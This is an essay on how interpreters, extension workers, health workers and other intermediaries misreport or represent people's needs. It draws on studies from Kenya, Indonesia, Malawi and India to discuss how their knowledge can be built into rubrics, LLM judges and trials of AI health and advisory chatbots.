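Interpreters have long disagreed about how much they should do besides translating. On one view, the interpreter is a conduit who only relays what each person says. The main argument for this view is that an interpreter has a lot of power, since she is usually the only person in the room who understands everything. If she improves a patient's story or leaves out what seems irrelevant, neither the patient nor the doctor can tell.

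The opposing view is that an interpreter takes part in the conversation whether she wants to or not, because a literal translation doesn't always convey the meaning. Suppose the woman with low blood pressure tells a doctor through an interpreter that she will be fasting. The doctor imagines a day without food or water, but in the patient's house fasting means having fruit and milk. An interpreter who only converts the words has done nothing wrong as a conduit, but the doctor misunderstands the patient.

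Under the 2004 code, the interpreter should alert both of them that "fasting" might mean different things and let them sort it out. She shouldn't simply tell the doctor what Hindu women do, because a particular family may not follow the custom. This is a sensible rule for intermediaries in general. When a developer asks a health worker what her clients want, for example, she can suggest questions to ask them instead of answering for them.

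Garcia Beyaert (2015) proposes a middle position between the two views in a set of standards for community interpreters. The central idea is communicative autonomy, meaning that each person stays in control of what they communicate. So an interpreter can interrupt to point out a misunderstanding but leaves the explaining to the patient.

Interpreters' codes of ethics differ. The American Translators Association's *Comparing Codes of Ethics* examines three medical interpreting codes. All three require impartiality, but one doesn't specifically require accuracy and another has no rule about the boundaries of the interpreter's role.

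NCIHC is now revising its code as well. In its *Introduction to the Revised Code*, the council moves away from strict rules and encourages interpreters to choose whatever is most likely to lead to a good outcome in the circumstances. It replaces the principle named impartiality with one explained in *4. Equitable Practice*, which still requires interpreters to be objective and unbiased but also has them adapt to each person's needs.

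On advocacy during an appointment, though, the draft is stricter than the 2004 code. NCIHC's *9. Advocacy* requires objective, verifiable evidence of a risk of serious, imminent and avoidable harm, and the interpreter must already have raised the problem with the person who could correct it. After two decades of experience, the council's draft gives interpreters more discretion in general but less when they might override someone else. AI developers could reasonably copy that combination.

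### What interpreters get wrong

For *Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (2003), Flores and colleagues recorded 13 visits to a children's clinic that involved interpreting between English and Spanish. Hospital interpreters were used in six of the visits. In the others, whoever was available interpreted, including nurses, social workers and a patient's 11-year-old sibling. The researchers counted 396 errors in the transcripts, or about 31 per visit. Just over half were omissions.

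The researchers judged that 63% of the interpreters' errors could have affected the child's care. The share was 53% for hospital interpreters and 77% for untrained ones. One interpreter left out questions about drug allergies, and another told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears.

A larger study by Flores and colleagues (2012), *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, covered 57 visits to children's emergency departments and found 1,884 errors. This time the researchers judged that 18% of the errors could have had clinical consequences. The share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained ones and 20% with no interpreter, so by this measure having an untrained interpreter was no better than having none. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors, against 33 for those with less, and only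 2% of their errors could have had clinical consequences. As with the caseworkers in Los Angeles, years of experience made no significant difference, perhaps because interpreters who leave out a sentence seldom learn of the mistake.

Both studies measured potential harm, and nobody followed the children to see whether harm occurred. Judgments of which errors are potentially serious also seem to vary. The studies found nearly the same number of errors per visit (31 and 33), but about 19 were judged potentially serious in the first and about 6 in the second. The clinics were different, so some of that gap may be real.

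These studies supply a rubric for scoring AI translation. Scorers can count what a translation omits, adds, substitutes or editorialises, and then judge which errors matter medically. A trained interpreter, who understands both languages, is unusually well placed to count these errors. If a model shortened a rambling account of chest pain to two tidy sentences and dropped the part about the left arm, neither a Spanish-speaking patient nor an English-speaking doctor would notice. A doctor should probably still decide how serious each omission is.

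### A secret in the waiting room

Librarians and interpreters would disagree about the Collective Intelligence Project's example of a woman whose husband sometimes hits her and who wants to be safe without sending him to jail. Suppose she types this into a hospital's AI translation tool while waiting for her appointment, asks what a court could do, and adds that the doctor mustn't know.

A tool that followed the library code would find her the law on protection orders, show her the source, suggest where she could get legal advice, and tell nobody. Bunge would make an exception only if keeping the secret were highly certain to cause serious harm, or if a competent legal authority required disclosure.

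If the tool followed the interpreters' rules, it would explain that it translates everything she says in front of the doctor, and it would encourage her to tell the doctor herself. It wouldn't advise her about the law. Interpreters keep information confidential within the treating team, which includes the doctor. If she refused, NCIHC's 2004 code would permit disclosure as a last resort to prevent harm. CHIA (2017), the California interpreters' standards, treats telling the clinician about domestic violence as a moral obligation, subject to the law and the hospital's policies.

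The interpreters' rule makes sense if the doctor can help and will be discreet. It could be dangerous if the husband is sitting next to her when the doctor brings it up, and the abuse survivors in Prakash and colleagues' study often feared retaliation. The librarians' rule avoids that risk but could leave her alone with a list of legal options and a serious injury that the doctor can't explain. Whichever rule the developer chooses, the tool should display it before she starts typing, because she will already have told the tool what happened by the time she asks for secrecy.

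## When do intermediaries misreport what people need?

If an interpreter leaves out a question about allergies, a colleague could find the mistake by listening to a recording. Some misreporting is harder for a colleague to catch because they both know the same sort of clients, hold the same opinions and have the same reasons to cut a conversation short. Asking more intermediaries won't remove these shared errors, so a developer needs to know where they come from.

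### The farmers nobody visited

Intermediaries know the people they meet, who may differ greatly from the people they don't meet. Leonard, in *The Social Structure of the Agricultural Extension Service in the Western Province*, measured this difference in Kenya in 1970 and early 1971. His team interviewed 213 junior extension staff and asked those who worked directly with farmers to name everyone they had visited the week before. The staff also said whether each farmer grew hybrid maize, then a fairly new and very profitable crop, and whether the farm had a source of cash such as coffee, tea, cotton or improved cattle. A government survey of 637 farms in the province showed how common hybrid maize and these sources of cash were.

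| Farmers with | Share of all farmers | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid maize and a source of cash | 10% | 57% |
| Only one of them | 43% | 37% |
| Neither | 47% | 6% |

A farmer with both was about 44 times as likely to get a visit as a farmer with neither.

As an invented example, suppose a developer asks these extension workers what share of farmers could follow a chatbot's advice to buy fertiliser. The true figure is 90% for farmers with both, 60% for farmers with one and 20% for farmers with neither, which averages to 44% across all farmers. Among the farmers the workers visit, it is 75%. Even if every worker described last week's visits honestly, their average would be about 30 points too high.

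An employer's policy can skew what a whole workforce knows, so extension workers' focus on richer farmers may not simply reflect their own preferences. Schonherr and Mbugua's *New extension methods to speed up diffusion of agricultural innovations* explains that many governments deliberately aimed their services at the "most progressive" farmers and expected new methods to trickle down to the rest. Under a later system, extension workers had to go through selected "contact farmers", who were meant to pass the advice on to their neighbours. Ragasa (2019) notes that critics accused such schemes of picking richer farmers and sometimes of rewarding political supporters. The World Bank, explaining the need for its smallholder extension projects in Kenya, said that extension efforts had focused on men and large landowners, although 81% of farmers were smallholders and almost a third were women.

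In *Rural Poverty Unperceived*, Chambers (1980) gave a broader explanation of why outsiders overlook poor people. He wrote mainly about officials and researchers on short trips from the city. They stay near good roads, while the poorest families live further away. They visit villages that have a project to show, and talk to leaders, men, and people who already use the service. They come in the dry season, when travel is easy and food is plentiful. They are too polite to ask their hosts about failures, and they look for what their profession has trained them to see.

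Chambers thought some of these biases also affected people who lived and worked in the countryside. In one of his examples, agricultural and home economics staff in western Kenya each surveyed a random sample of 100 households where they worked. They all thought their samples contained too few progressive, educated households. One man complained that his 100 households had only one improved dairy cow between them, but this was twice the area's average of one per 200 households. A home economics worker twice burst into tears at the poverty she saw, and said, "These people do not come to my meetings."

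Chambers admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and that some biases work in the opposite direction, since doctors mostly see the sick and nutritionists focus on the malnourished. A health worker might overestimate how many women faint during a fast because the women who faint are the ones who send for her.

Other sources often miss the same people, though. A panel of chatbot users includes nobody without access to a phone, and the farmers who answered the survey about AI advisory services in Kenya and Bihar had more schooling than most farmers. An extension worker who spends 6% of his visits on the poorest farmers at least meets a few of them. A developer could ask him about each kind of farmer separately and then weight each answer by the number of farmers of that kind. In the invented example, this would give the correct 44% if he judged each kind correctly. But he probably knows least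 about the poorest farmers, who make up nearly half of the total.

Some evidence also favours contact farmers. In *Social Learning in Agriculture*, Behaghel, Gignoux and Macours found that a simple contact-farmer programme raised the revenues of small dairy farmers in Uganda, and differences among the farmers didn't seem to limit its effect. This suggests that advice can spread from a few selected farmers to others, but it doesn't show whether knowledge of what poorer farmers need travels the other way.

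### When a truthful answer scores as harmful

A worker may know her clients well and still disapprove of what they want. Contraception is a well-documented case. Calhoun, Speizer and colleagues surveyed family planning providers in six Indian cities for *Provider imposed restrictions to clients' access to family planning in urban Uttar Pradesh, India* (2013). Providers restricted access to contraceptives based on the client's age, marital status, number of children and partner's consent, even without a medical reason. Schwandt, Speizer and Corroon (2017) found similar restrictions in urban Nigeria, most commonly a minimum age.

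These surveys recorded what providers said about their own practice, so they don't show how often providers turned people away. Some of the providers had clinical training, so a developer can't avoid the problem by replacing community workers with clinicians.

Researchers use the term gatekeeping for an intermediary's control over what information or service reaches a person. A worker who helps to write a rubric can extend this control to people she never meets. Suppose an unmarried woman of 19 asks a chatbot whether the contraceptive pill would stop her from having children later. A truthful answer explains that the pill doesn't cause infertility, asks about conditions such as past blood clots that could make it unsafe for her, and tells her where to get it. Another answer only tells her to wait until she is married. An invented rubric from a disapproving worker might score them like this:

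| Criterion | Points | Truthful answer | "Wait until marriage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the pill doesn't cause infertility | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Asks about conditions that make it unsafe | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Advises an unmarried woman to wait | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tells an unmarried woman where to get the pill | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total | | −1 | 5 |

The worker got the medical facts right, and her rubric rewards them, but a model trained on these scores would learn to lecture. The usual checks on a rubric wouldn't catch this, because an LLM judge could apply the last criterion consistently and other workers with the same norms would agree with it.

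A developer could look for such norms by showing raters the same question and answer twice, changing only whether the woman is married. If a rater finds the answer less safe for the unmarried woman, the developer should ask the rater what harm could follow. The rater may have a good reply, for example that the woman's brothers might find the pills and beat her. A physician could overlook that risk, so the rubric should then reward advice about keeping contraception private. If the rater can only say that unmarried women shouldn't need the pill, the developer has learned about the rater's values, not the client's needs.

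In *The Complex Position of the Intermediary in Telecenters and Community Multimedia Centers*, Bailur and Masiero review research on gatekeeping, including Barzilai-Nahon's argument that people's relationship with a gatekeeper depends partly on what alternatives they have. A young woman might use a chatbot as an alternative to a disapproving worker, much as ASHAs asked ASHABot things they wouldn't ask a supervisor. But if the same worker wrote the chatbot's rubric, the woman would get the same lecture from the chatbot.

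### Villagers against a formula

Intermediaries might also favour their friends and relatives. Economists have tested this in aid programmes, where local people help to decide which households are poor enough to receive money. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, ran an experiment with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. The selected households got a single payment of about $3, slightly more than a labourer earned in a day. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood one of three ways to choose them:

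- *Formula*: officials recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and used them to predict how much the household spent per person.
- *Community meeting*: residents ranked every household from richest to poorest. A facilitator held up two name cards, asked which household was better off, and hung the cards on a string across the room. He then added the other households one by one.
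- *Hybrid*: residents ranked the households, and officials then applied the formula to those near the bottom.

Surveyors had measured what a sample of households spent beforehand. Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a household below the poverty line missed out or one above it got the money. The formula misclassified 30% of households, and both methods that involved a meeting misclassified roughly 3 percentage points more. Most of the extra errors involved households near the poverty line, and simulations of larger payments showed no significant difference between the methods in their effect on poverty.

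The formula therefore did slightly better by the government's standard, spending. In the survey, residents had also applied their own standard, ranking some of their neighbours by wealth and placing themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The table shows the approximate correlation between these rankings and those from each method, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

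| Compared with | Formula | Community meeting | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured spending | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The meetings matched people's ratings of their own poverty better than the formula did. Surveyors had collected those ratings before anyone mentioned the payments, so people couldn't have adjusted them to justify the result.

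Residents' rankings contained information about households' spending that the formula's 49 facts had missed, so ignorance doesn't explain why the rankings departed from the spending figures. Residents also considered how well a household could earn a living, and they ranked widows as poorer than the widows' spending suggested. A developer who took spending as the ground truth would have recorded these judgements as errors.

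To test for favouritism, Alatas and colleagues restricted half of the meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head, typically people such as teachers and religious leaders. The error rate at these meetings was no higher than at open meetings. Local leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to receive the money when open meetings decided than under the formula.

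In this experiment, the restricted meetings most closely resemble a panel of frontline intermediaries. A few well-connected people spoke for more than fifty households, and their rankings matched residents' self-ratings about as well as rankings from open meetings did. This is among the best direct evidence that intermediaries can report what people think without favouring their own. However, $3 isn't much of a temptation, and programme staff posted the list of recipients publicly.

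Residents were also happier when the community decided. They made about 60% fewer complaints than under the formula, and 94% of neighbourhood heads considered the method appropriate, compared with 57% under the formula. But satisfaction was no higher after open meetings than after restricted ones, which far fewer people attended. Alatas and colleagues think people may have liked knowing that someone local had decided, as well as liking the list itself. Patients might likewise rate a chatbot higher if its developer advertises that health workers designed it, even if its answers are no better.

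### Chiefs, relatives and fertiliser

Village chiefs in Malawi are a harder test. Most inherit the position, and they largely decide who in the village gets government vouchers for fertiliser and seed. In 2012 they also chose who received emergency food aid. The government doesn't check their choices. *Decentralization and efficiency of subsidy targeting* compares the chiefs' choices with those a formula would have produced. Basurto, Dupas and Robinson (2020) surveyed 1,559 households in 61 villages for the comparison. They didn't run an experiment, and they fitted the formula to data from the same households, which probably makes it look better than it is.

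When need is measured by food spending, the chiefs wrongly left out 14% to 16% of households, depending on the programme and year, while the formula would have left out 10% to 14%. An equal number of households wrongly received aid, so these figures must be doubled to be comparable with the 30% in Indonesia. By number of mistakes alone, the chiefs did no better than a lottery. In 2012, though, their mistakes were much less serious than a lottery's would have been, because most involved households near the cut-off.

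The chiefs did favour their relatives, who were 11 percentage points more likely to get food aid than similar households. Basurto and colleagues estimated how much this mattered with a simple product:

cost of favouritism = α × d × g

Here α is the share of households related to the chief (0.27), d is the relatives' proportional advantage in getting aid (0.19), and g is the proportional difference in spending between relatives and other households (0.053). The result is about 0.003, so favouritism raised the average spending of the households that got aid by only 0.3%. The effect is so small because the chiefs' relatives were about as poor as everyone else. If the relatives had spent twice as much as other households, g would be 1 and the effect would be about 5%.

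The same reasoning applies to a health worker who judges an answer mainly with her own relatives in mind. Her report will mislead a developer only to the extent that her relatives' needs differ from other people's. The difference could be very small for advice on fevers and large for advice on a disease that mostly affects another caste or neighbourhood.

Chiefs also used knowledge that the formula lacked. They gave more food aid to households recently hit by drought or flood, although the paper's text and its table disagree on whether the difference was 4 or 8 percentage points. They also gave more fertiliser to the households that expected it to increase their harvest most. This pattern was stronger in villages where households shared more with one another, so that a big harvest on one farm could help the others. Some of the chiefs' apparent errors may therefore have come from trying to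 grow more food for the village.

The government hadn't asked for that. Its guidelines told chiefs to help poor farmers and to consider vulnerable people, such as the elderly and the disabled, who may be less able to make good use of fertiliser. When Basurto and colleagues asked chiefs how they chose, the chiefs mostly named need. Their answers were closer to the guidelines than to what they did. A developer who asks health workers only for general principles could get the ones in their training manual, so it helps to ask them to judge particular cases too.

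### Answers that suit a busy worker

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of how working conditions affect what public employees do. It covers teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly, have wide discretion, and never have enough time for everyone. These workers ration help by making people wait, telling them less, or choosing the cases most likely to succeed. They sort people into a few types and handle each type by routine. Over time, they may change their idea of what clients need or can benefit from, so that the job seems possible.

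That last adjustment is especially awkward for a developer, because the worker would sincerely report her reduced idea of what her clients need. A health worker with forty houses to visit can say "don't fast" in a few seconds. Asking about medicines, finding out what fasting means in that family and agreeing on when to stop might take fifteen minutes at each house. After some years, she may well believe that women only want a quick yes or no. A chatbot doesn't have her time limits, so a rule meant to save her time would needlessly make its answers worse.

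The Indonesian experiment suggests how quickly tiredness can affect judgement. Residents ranked households in random order, in meetings that averaged about an hour and forty minutes. Error rates were 5 to 10 percentage points lower for the first household than for those ranked in the second half of the meeting. Residents did slightly better than the formula at the start and clearly worse by the end. Households that came up late were also more likely to get the money, mainly because residents wrongly included richer ones. The estimates are imprecise, but a developer who asks health workers to rate a hundred answers after a day's work should at least shuffle the answers.

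Employers and local business can also give intermediaries reasons to neglect what clients need. In *Agricultural Extension*, a World Bank evaluation of the Kenyan projects, Gautam (2000) blamed inappropriate incentives for an extension service that wasn't accountable or responsive to farmers. Bailur and Masiero give the example of a worker at a village information centre who is reluctant to publish crop prices because doing so could damage her relationship with the local middlemen.

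An intermediary's self-interest can be hard to distinguish from good advice. Oreglia and Srinivasan (2019), in *Human and non-human intermediation in rural agricultural markets*, interviewed a tea grower and small trader in Myanmar who usually sold tea locally because buyers in a nearby town, though they paid slightly more, took two or three months to pay. Suppose a local broker who buys tea from such growers rates a chatbot's advice to sell in the town as unhelpful. He may be right, since a family that needs cash this week can't wait months for it, but he would also lose business if growers took the advice. A developer could ask a few growers, rather than the broker, whether they would wait for the higher price.

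Some shortcuts help clients. If a health worker prefers short answers because she has learned that nobody remembers more than two instructions, her preference is useful evidence about what her patients need. It may help to ask her whether she would still want the short answer if she had a free afternoon with the family. If she would, her preference is probably based on the family's needs, not her schedule.

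### Who may speak for whom

On one view, even accurate reports from intermediaries aren't enough, because people have a claim to take part in decisions about a system that will advise them. Suppose a health worker could predict perfectly which answer every woman in her village would prefer. The women still wouldn't have chosen her to speak for them, and they couldn't replace her if they disliked the result.

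How much this matters depends on what the developer uses the report for. "Many families here break the fast with fruit" is a statement of fact, and the health worker needs no special authority to make it. But "The chatbot should tell women to get their mother-in-law's permission before changing the fast" is a decision about who has a say over a woman's body. The health worker may know how families would react to either choice, but that doesn't entitle her to decide for the women.

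People sometimes accept the authority of leaders they didn't elect. The Malawian chiefs inherited their positions, yet in a 2008–2009 survey that Basurto and colleagues cite, 71% of Malawians wanted traditional leaders to have more influence in local government. A community might also be glad to let a trusted health worker speak for it, but a developer would have to ask the community to find out. Even if most people trust the worker, a young woman who expects the worker to side with her parents may not want the worker to speak for her.

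Defenders of intermediaries can reply that some people can't safely or practically be asked. A woman whose husband reads her messages may be in danger if a researcher contacts her. Someone in the middle of a mental health crisis can't be expected to fill in a questionnaire. Chambers pointed out that people who have died or moved away can't be interviewed either, and that they may include many of the most deprived. If a developer leaves these people out, the system will still give answers that affect others like them, based on the developer's assumptions. A caseworker who has helped fifty women leave violent husbands is a much better source than those assumptions.

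This argument is strong for the people it covers, but it covers fewer people than a developer in a hurry might think. The Kenyan households that never came to meetings could be reached once staff were given a random list and told to visit. Prakash and colleagues found 114 survivors of technology-facilitated abuse who were willing to rate chatbot answers. The survivors couldn't speak for everyone still living with an abuser, but they knew things about living with one that no caseworker had experienced. Cost is often the real obstacle to asking people, but that is a reason to ask a few of them rather than none. If the health worker speaks for a woman only because the woman can't speak safely, the health worker's authority to do so should end once the woman can speak safely for herself.

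### Unpaid and undervalued work

Using intermediaries' knowledge can be unfair to the intermediaries too. The community health workers in Rwanda recorded their 7,143 questions without pay. If each question took five minutes to think of and record, which is only a guess, they worked about 600 hours.

Developers may also undervalue intermediaries' expertise. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan interviewed AI developers whose projects in low-resource settings relied on field workers for data. The developers wanted models to reproduce what these workers knew, yet tended to treat them only as data collectors. Some developers described the workers as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and projects used surveillance and game-like rewards to get better data from them.

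Rewarding and monitoring workers can make their reports worse. Workers who earn points for each completed form have a reason to rush, and those who know a supervisor is watching have a reason to leave out whatever might look bad. The developer may then take the poor data as proof that field workers are careless. A developer could have made a similar mistake by calling the supervisors who ignored ASHABot's questions lazy, when many were overworked or afraid of looking ignorant.

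Paying intermediaries would help, and would also change who takes part. Without pay, participants tend to be people who have time to spare or whose employer has told them to cooperate. The health worker with the most patients may have the most to report and the least time to report it. If the health ministry runs the programme and also employs her, she may not feel free to refuse, or to say that the chatbot's advice is useless.

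## How can intermediaries' knowledge be built into training and testing?

A developer could give each group the work that suits it. Health workers know which questions come up and why people don't follow good advice, physicians are better at checking medical facts, and users can say whether they would accept an answer. The procedure below uses all three groups. Teams in several countries have tried parts of it, but none of their projects included every step.

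| Step | Who does it | Tried or proposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real questions | Intermediaries | Tried in Rwanda, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Name common misreadings, practical barriers and points for referral | Intermediaries | Partly tried, in the loose interviews behind Samiksha |
| Check the facts | Domain experts | Tried often |
| Judge whether answers are acceptable | End users | Tried with small panels, such as eight potential patients in Lagos |
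| Write the rubric | All three groups | Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics; a rubric that marks which group each line came from is a proposal |
| Record disagreements | Developer | Mostly a proposal, since panels usually settle on one score |

### Collecting questions from nurses

*Designing Trust*, by the global health organisation PATH, is the most detailed guide to collecting questions. It is based on the Rwandan project with community health workers and on similar projects in Kenya and Nigeria. In Kenya, 145 nurses from primary care clinics attended two-day workshops. They learned a template on the first day, and on the second each nurse described 40 to 50 cases and the question each case had raised. A note-taker guided each group. Fifty-one clinicians then answered 5,107 of the questions. Wanjiru and Newton (2025) report in *Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI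 in health care* that the cases included decisions such as which laboratory test to order when working alone.

PATH had planned for 125 nurses to supply 40 questions each. Some invited nurses didn't come, some who came ran out of cases, and some of the questions weren't good enough to use. PATH therefore advises other teams to invite more people and collect more questions than they need.

The workshops also relied on memory. A nurse who has to produce 40 cases in a day will probably remember the frightening ones better than the routine ones. Nurses who keep a journal or fill in an online form can record questions as they arise, but PATH found this slower or harder to check for quality. In Nigeria, 283 community health workers used a website for three months and could attach photographs, for example of a rash. Recording questions as they arise is the better method for a developer who wants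 to know how often a question comes up.

Random sampling can leave out rare problems that nurses have identified. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* tested models on a random 507 of the 5,107 Kenyan cases. A problem mentioned in only five of those 5,107 cases would have had about a 41% chance of appearing in the sample. Developers ask nurses partly to find problems that nobody else would think of, so they should reserve some test cases for rare problems.

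PATH calls the nurses "users", which makes sense for a tool that nurses operate. Licensed doctors score the answers on 11 criteria, including clear communication and fit with local circumstances. Patients have no part in the procedure, so if the chatbot will talk to patients, the developer needs to add them.

After collecting the questions, the developer could ask health workers what people misunderstand when they hear the usual answer to each one, what stops people from following it, and when they would send the person asking to a clinic. Asking about particular cases is also how researchers got the neonatal nurses to explain what they knew about infections.

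### A rubric for a question about iron tablets

Suppose a woman writes, "I am six months pregnant and the iron tablets make me vomit. Can I stop taking them?" The question, the opinions and the points below are invented.

| A good answer would... | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her to keep taking iron in some form, because anaemia makes bleeding at birth more dangerous | +5 | Physician |
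| Send her to a clinic the same day if she faints, is breathless at rest or can't keep water down | +6 | Physician |
| Explain that iron often turns stools black | +3 | Health worker; physician confirmed it |
| Explain that iron won't make the baby too big to deliver | +2 | Health worker; physician confirmed it |
| Say what to do if the health post has run out of tablets | +2 | Health worker |
| Take the vomiting seriously and not scold her | +3 | Pregnant women |
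| Be short enough to repeat after hearing it once | +3 | Pregnant women |
| Suggest taking the tablet with the evening meal | −4 or +4 | Physician against, health worker in favour |

A physician could have confirmed that black stools are normal but might not have thought to mention it. The health worker raised it because she has seen women throw their tablets away after noticing the colour. For lines like this one, the developer should record who raised the point and who checked it.

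The pregnant women want a short answer, which conflicts with several other lines. To find out how much an answer can include, the developer could play women a longer and a shorter version on a phone, ask which they would follow, and have them repeat the advice in their own words.

The line about the evening meal is the one on which the sources conflict. ASHABot and its most active user disagreed about the same thing. The chatbot, which recommended an empty stomach, was right about absorption, since food reduces the amount of iron the body takes up. But a tablet that a woman vomits or throws away does her no good. The amount of iron she gets is

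iron absorbed = iron prescribed × share of tablets she takes and keeps down × share absorbed from each

Suppose a woman absorbs 10% of the iron in each tablet she takes on an empty stomach, but takes only four of every ten tablets. With food, she absorbs 6% and takes eight of every ten. She then absorbs 4% of the prescribed iron on an empty stomach and 4.8% with food. At these rates, she gets more iron by taking the tablets with food if that leads her to take over two thirds more of them. The physician knows more about absorption, and the health worker probably knows more about how many tablets women take. Counting the tablets left in some women's packets would show whether the health worker is right.

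Averaging the two scores would cancel them out. The developer would do better to keep both scores, the reason each group gave, and what evidence would change its mind, then look for a solution that fits the disagreement. Here, the answer could recommend an empty stomach for women who tolerate it and food for women who vomit. If the groups agreed on the facts but differed over how much discomfort is worth bearing, the answer could explain the choice and leave it to the woman.

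PATH instead has two doctors score each answer and discuss it if their scores are more than a point apart. If they still disagree, a third, usually more senior doctor decides. PATH tells panels to keep detailed records of this. The method works well when one doctor has misread something. But on a panel of one health worker and two doctors, the doctors could outvote the health worker whenever she knew something they didn't.

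### Tired experts and missing safety lines

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar plan went in practice. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a team building a chatbot to advise instructors at an American university. The domain experts were consultants who give instructors the same kind of advice in person, so they were also intermediaries.

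The team first wanted to record real consultations but gave up because recording could have damaged the trust between consultants and instructors, who sometimes reveal things that could hurt their careers. It then staged four conversations, which took too much work to clean up. Finally, it built a simulated instructor, which the consultants advised by typing. Eighteen consultants produced more than 130 dialogues this way, but the simulator kept raising similar problems. One consultant could manage only two or three dialogues at a time and suggested speaking instead of typing.

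The team considered 130 dialogues too few for training, so it generated synthetic ones in the same style until it had 1,000. It didn't check the synthetic dialogues directly before using them. The same method, used with health workers, could copy one worker's odd habit into dozens of training examples.

Six experts then helped revise the criteria for an LLM judge in three 90-minute workshops. Some found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria, not the chatbot. They also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their changes were small. They asked for a way to see this and for time to read the criteria beforehand. Both would be easy to provide, and health workers who have never used an AI system would probably need them even more.

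The experts also found it tedious to score whole conversations, so the developers took over, reasoning that they now had a fair idea of how the experts would score. This is perspective-taking, and Szymanski and colleagues don't report testing its accuracy. A developer in this position could have the experts score a random tenth of the answers and measure how much the team's scores differ from theirs.

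The team was also inclined to treat a criterion as unimportant if nearly every answer got a perfect score on it. That makes sense when choosing between two models, but it is risky for safety. Even if every current model sends a breathless pregnant woman to a clinic, the rubric should keep that criterion to catch a later model that doesn't.

Some consultants worried about giving away their expertise. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," said one, who joked that the team was trying to take the consultant's job. The consultants were more comfortable because their own university ran the project, and said they would have been less willing to help a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend consent forms that state whether contributions will go into training, testing or a product. They also recommend giving experts regular chances to review what the team has made from their work.

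### Which lines can an LLM judge score?

A developer can't pay people to score every answer after every change to a model, so LLM judges will do most of the scoring at scale.

*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* tested LLM judges on the Rwandan health workers' questions that Rutunda and colleagues had collected. Five LLM judges and six expert clinicians scored answers on 11 criteria. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four, and combining judges into a jury added one more. GPT-5 was consistently too harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro too lenient, and the judges did substantially worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Newer models may do better, but the clinicians also disagreed with one another, which limits how closely any judge could match them.

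A newer South African study, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), had better results. Three models scored diagnoses for 300 hospital cases, and the researchers averaged their scores. Panels of two specialists had already scored 330 of these diagnoses from 1 to 5. The averaged scores put the diagnoses in roughly the same order as the specialists' scores but were lower, and the individual models rarely gave a 5.

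Rouillard and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which learns a conversion from the jury's scale to the specialists' scale. If specialists typically give a 4 where the jury gives a 3, the conversion turns a 3 into a 4. The conversion never ranks a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one. After the correction, the jury agreed with the original specialists at least as well as a second set of human panels did, though the second panels scored only 30 diagnoses.

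The jury had an easier task than the judges in Rwanda because it received the specialists' own diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer and only had to compare two diagnoses. A health worker's rubric line about black stools gives a judge similar help, but a line like "Does not scold her" gives much less. Correcting a judge's scale also doesn't help if the judge ranks answers in the wrong order, as the judges in Samiksha often seem to have done.

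Using several models doesn't remove the errors they share. Rouillard and colleagues looked for diagnoses that the specialists considered dangerous and a model rated as much safer. At least one of the three models made this mistake in eight cases, and at least two made it in five of those. In one case, the specialists had been more worried about a stroke because the patient was young, but the jury wasn't given the patient's age. A judge scoring the answer about iron would likewise need to be told whether the woman will hear it as a voice message.

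An LLM judge's assessment may also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found this for French medical answers. Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own diagnoses or those of models from the same company.

These results suggest checking an LLM judge one rubric line at a time, in every language the chatbot will use. The developer can then use the judge for the lines where its scores match people's, and keep paying people to score the rest. Rouillard and colleagues also suggest using the jury to find the diagnoses most likely to be wrong, so that experts can spend their time on those.

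### Better notes and uncertain outcomes at Penda Health

Even a judge that perfectly reproduces people's ratings will reproduce their mistakes. To find those mistakes, a developer has to compare the ratings with what happens to patients.

Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, did this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The tool reads what the officer types into the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits, found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Reviewers identified these errors from the patients' records. All the officers surveyed said the tool had improved the care they gave.

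A trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases were treatment failures, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

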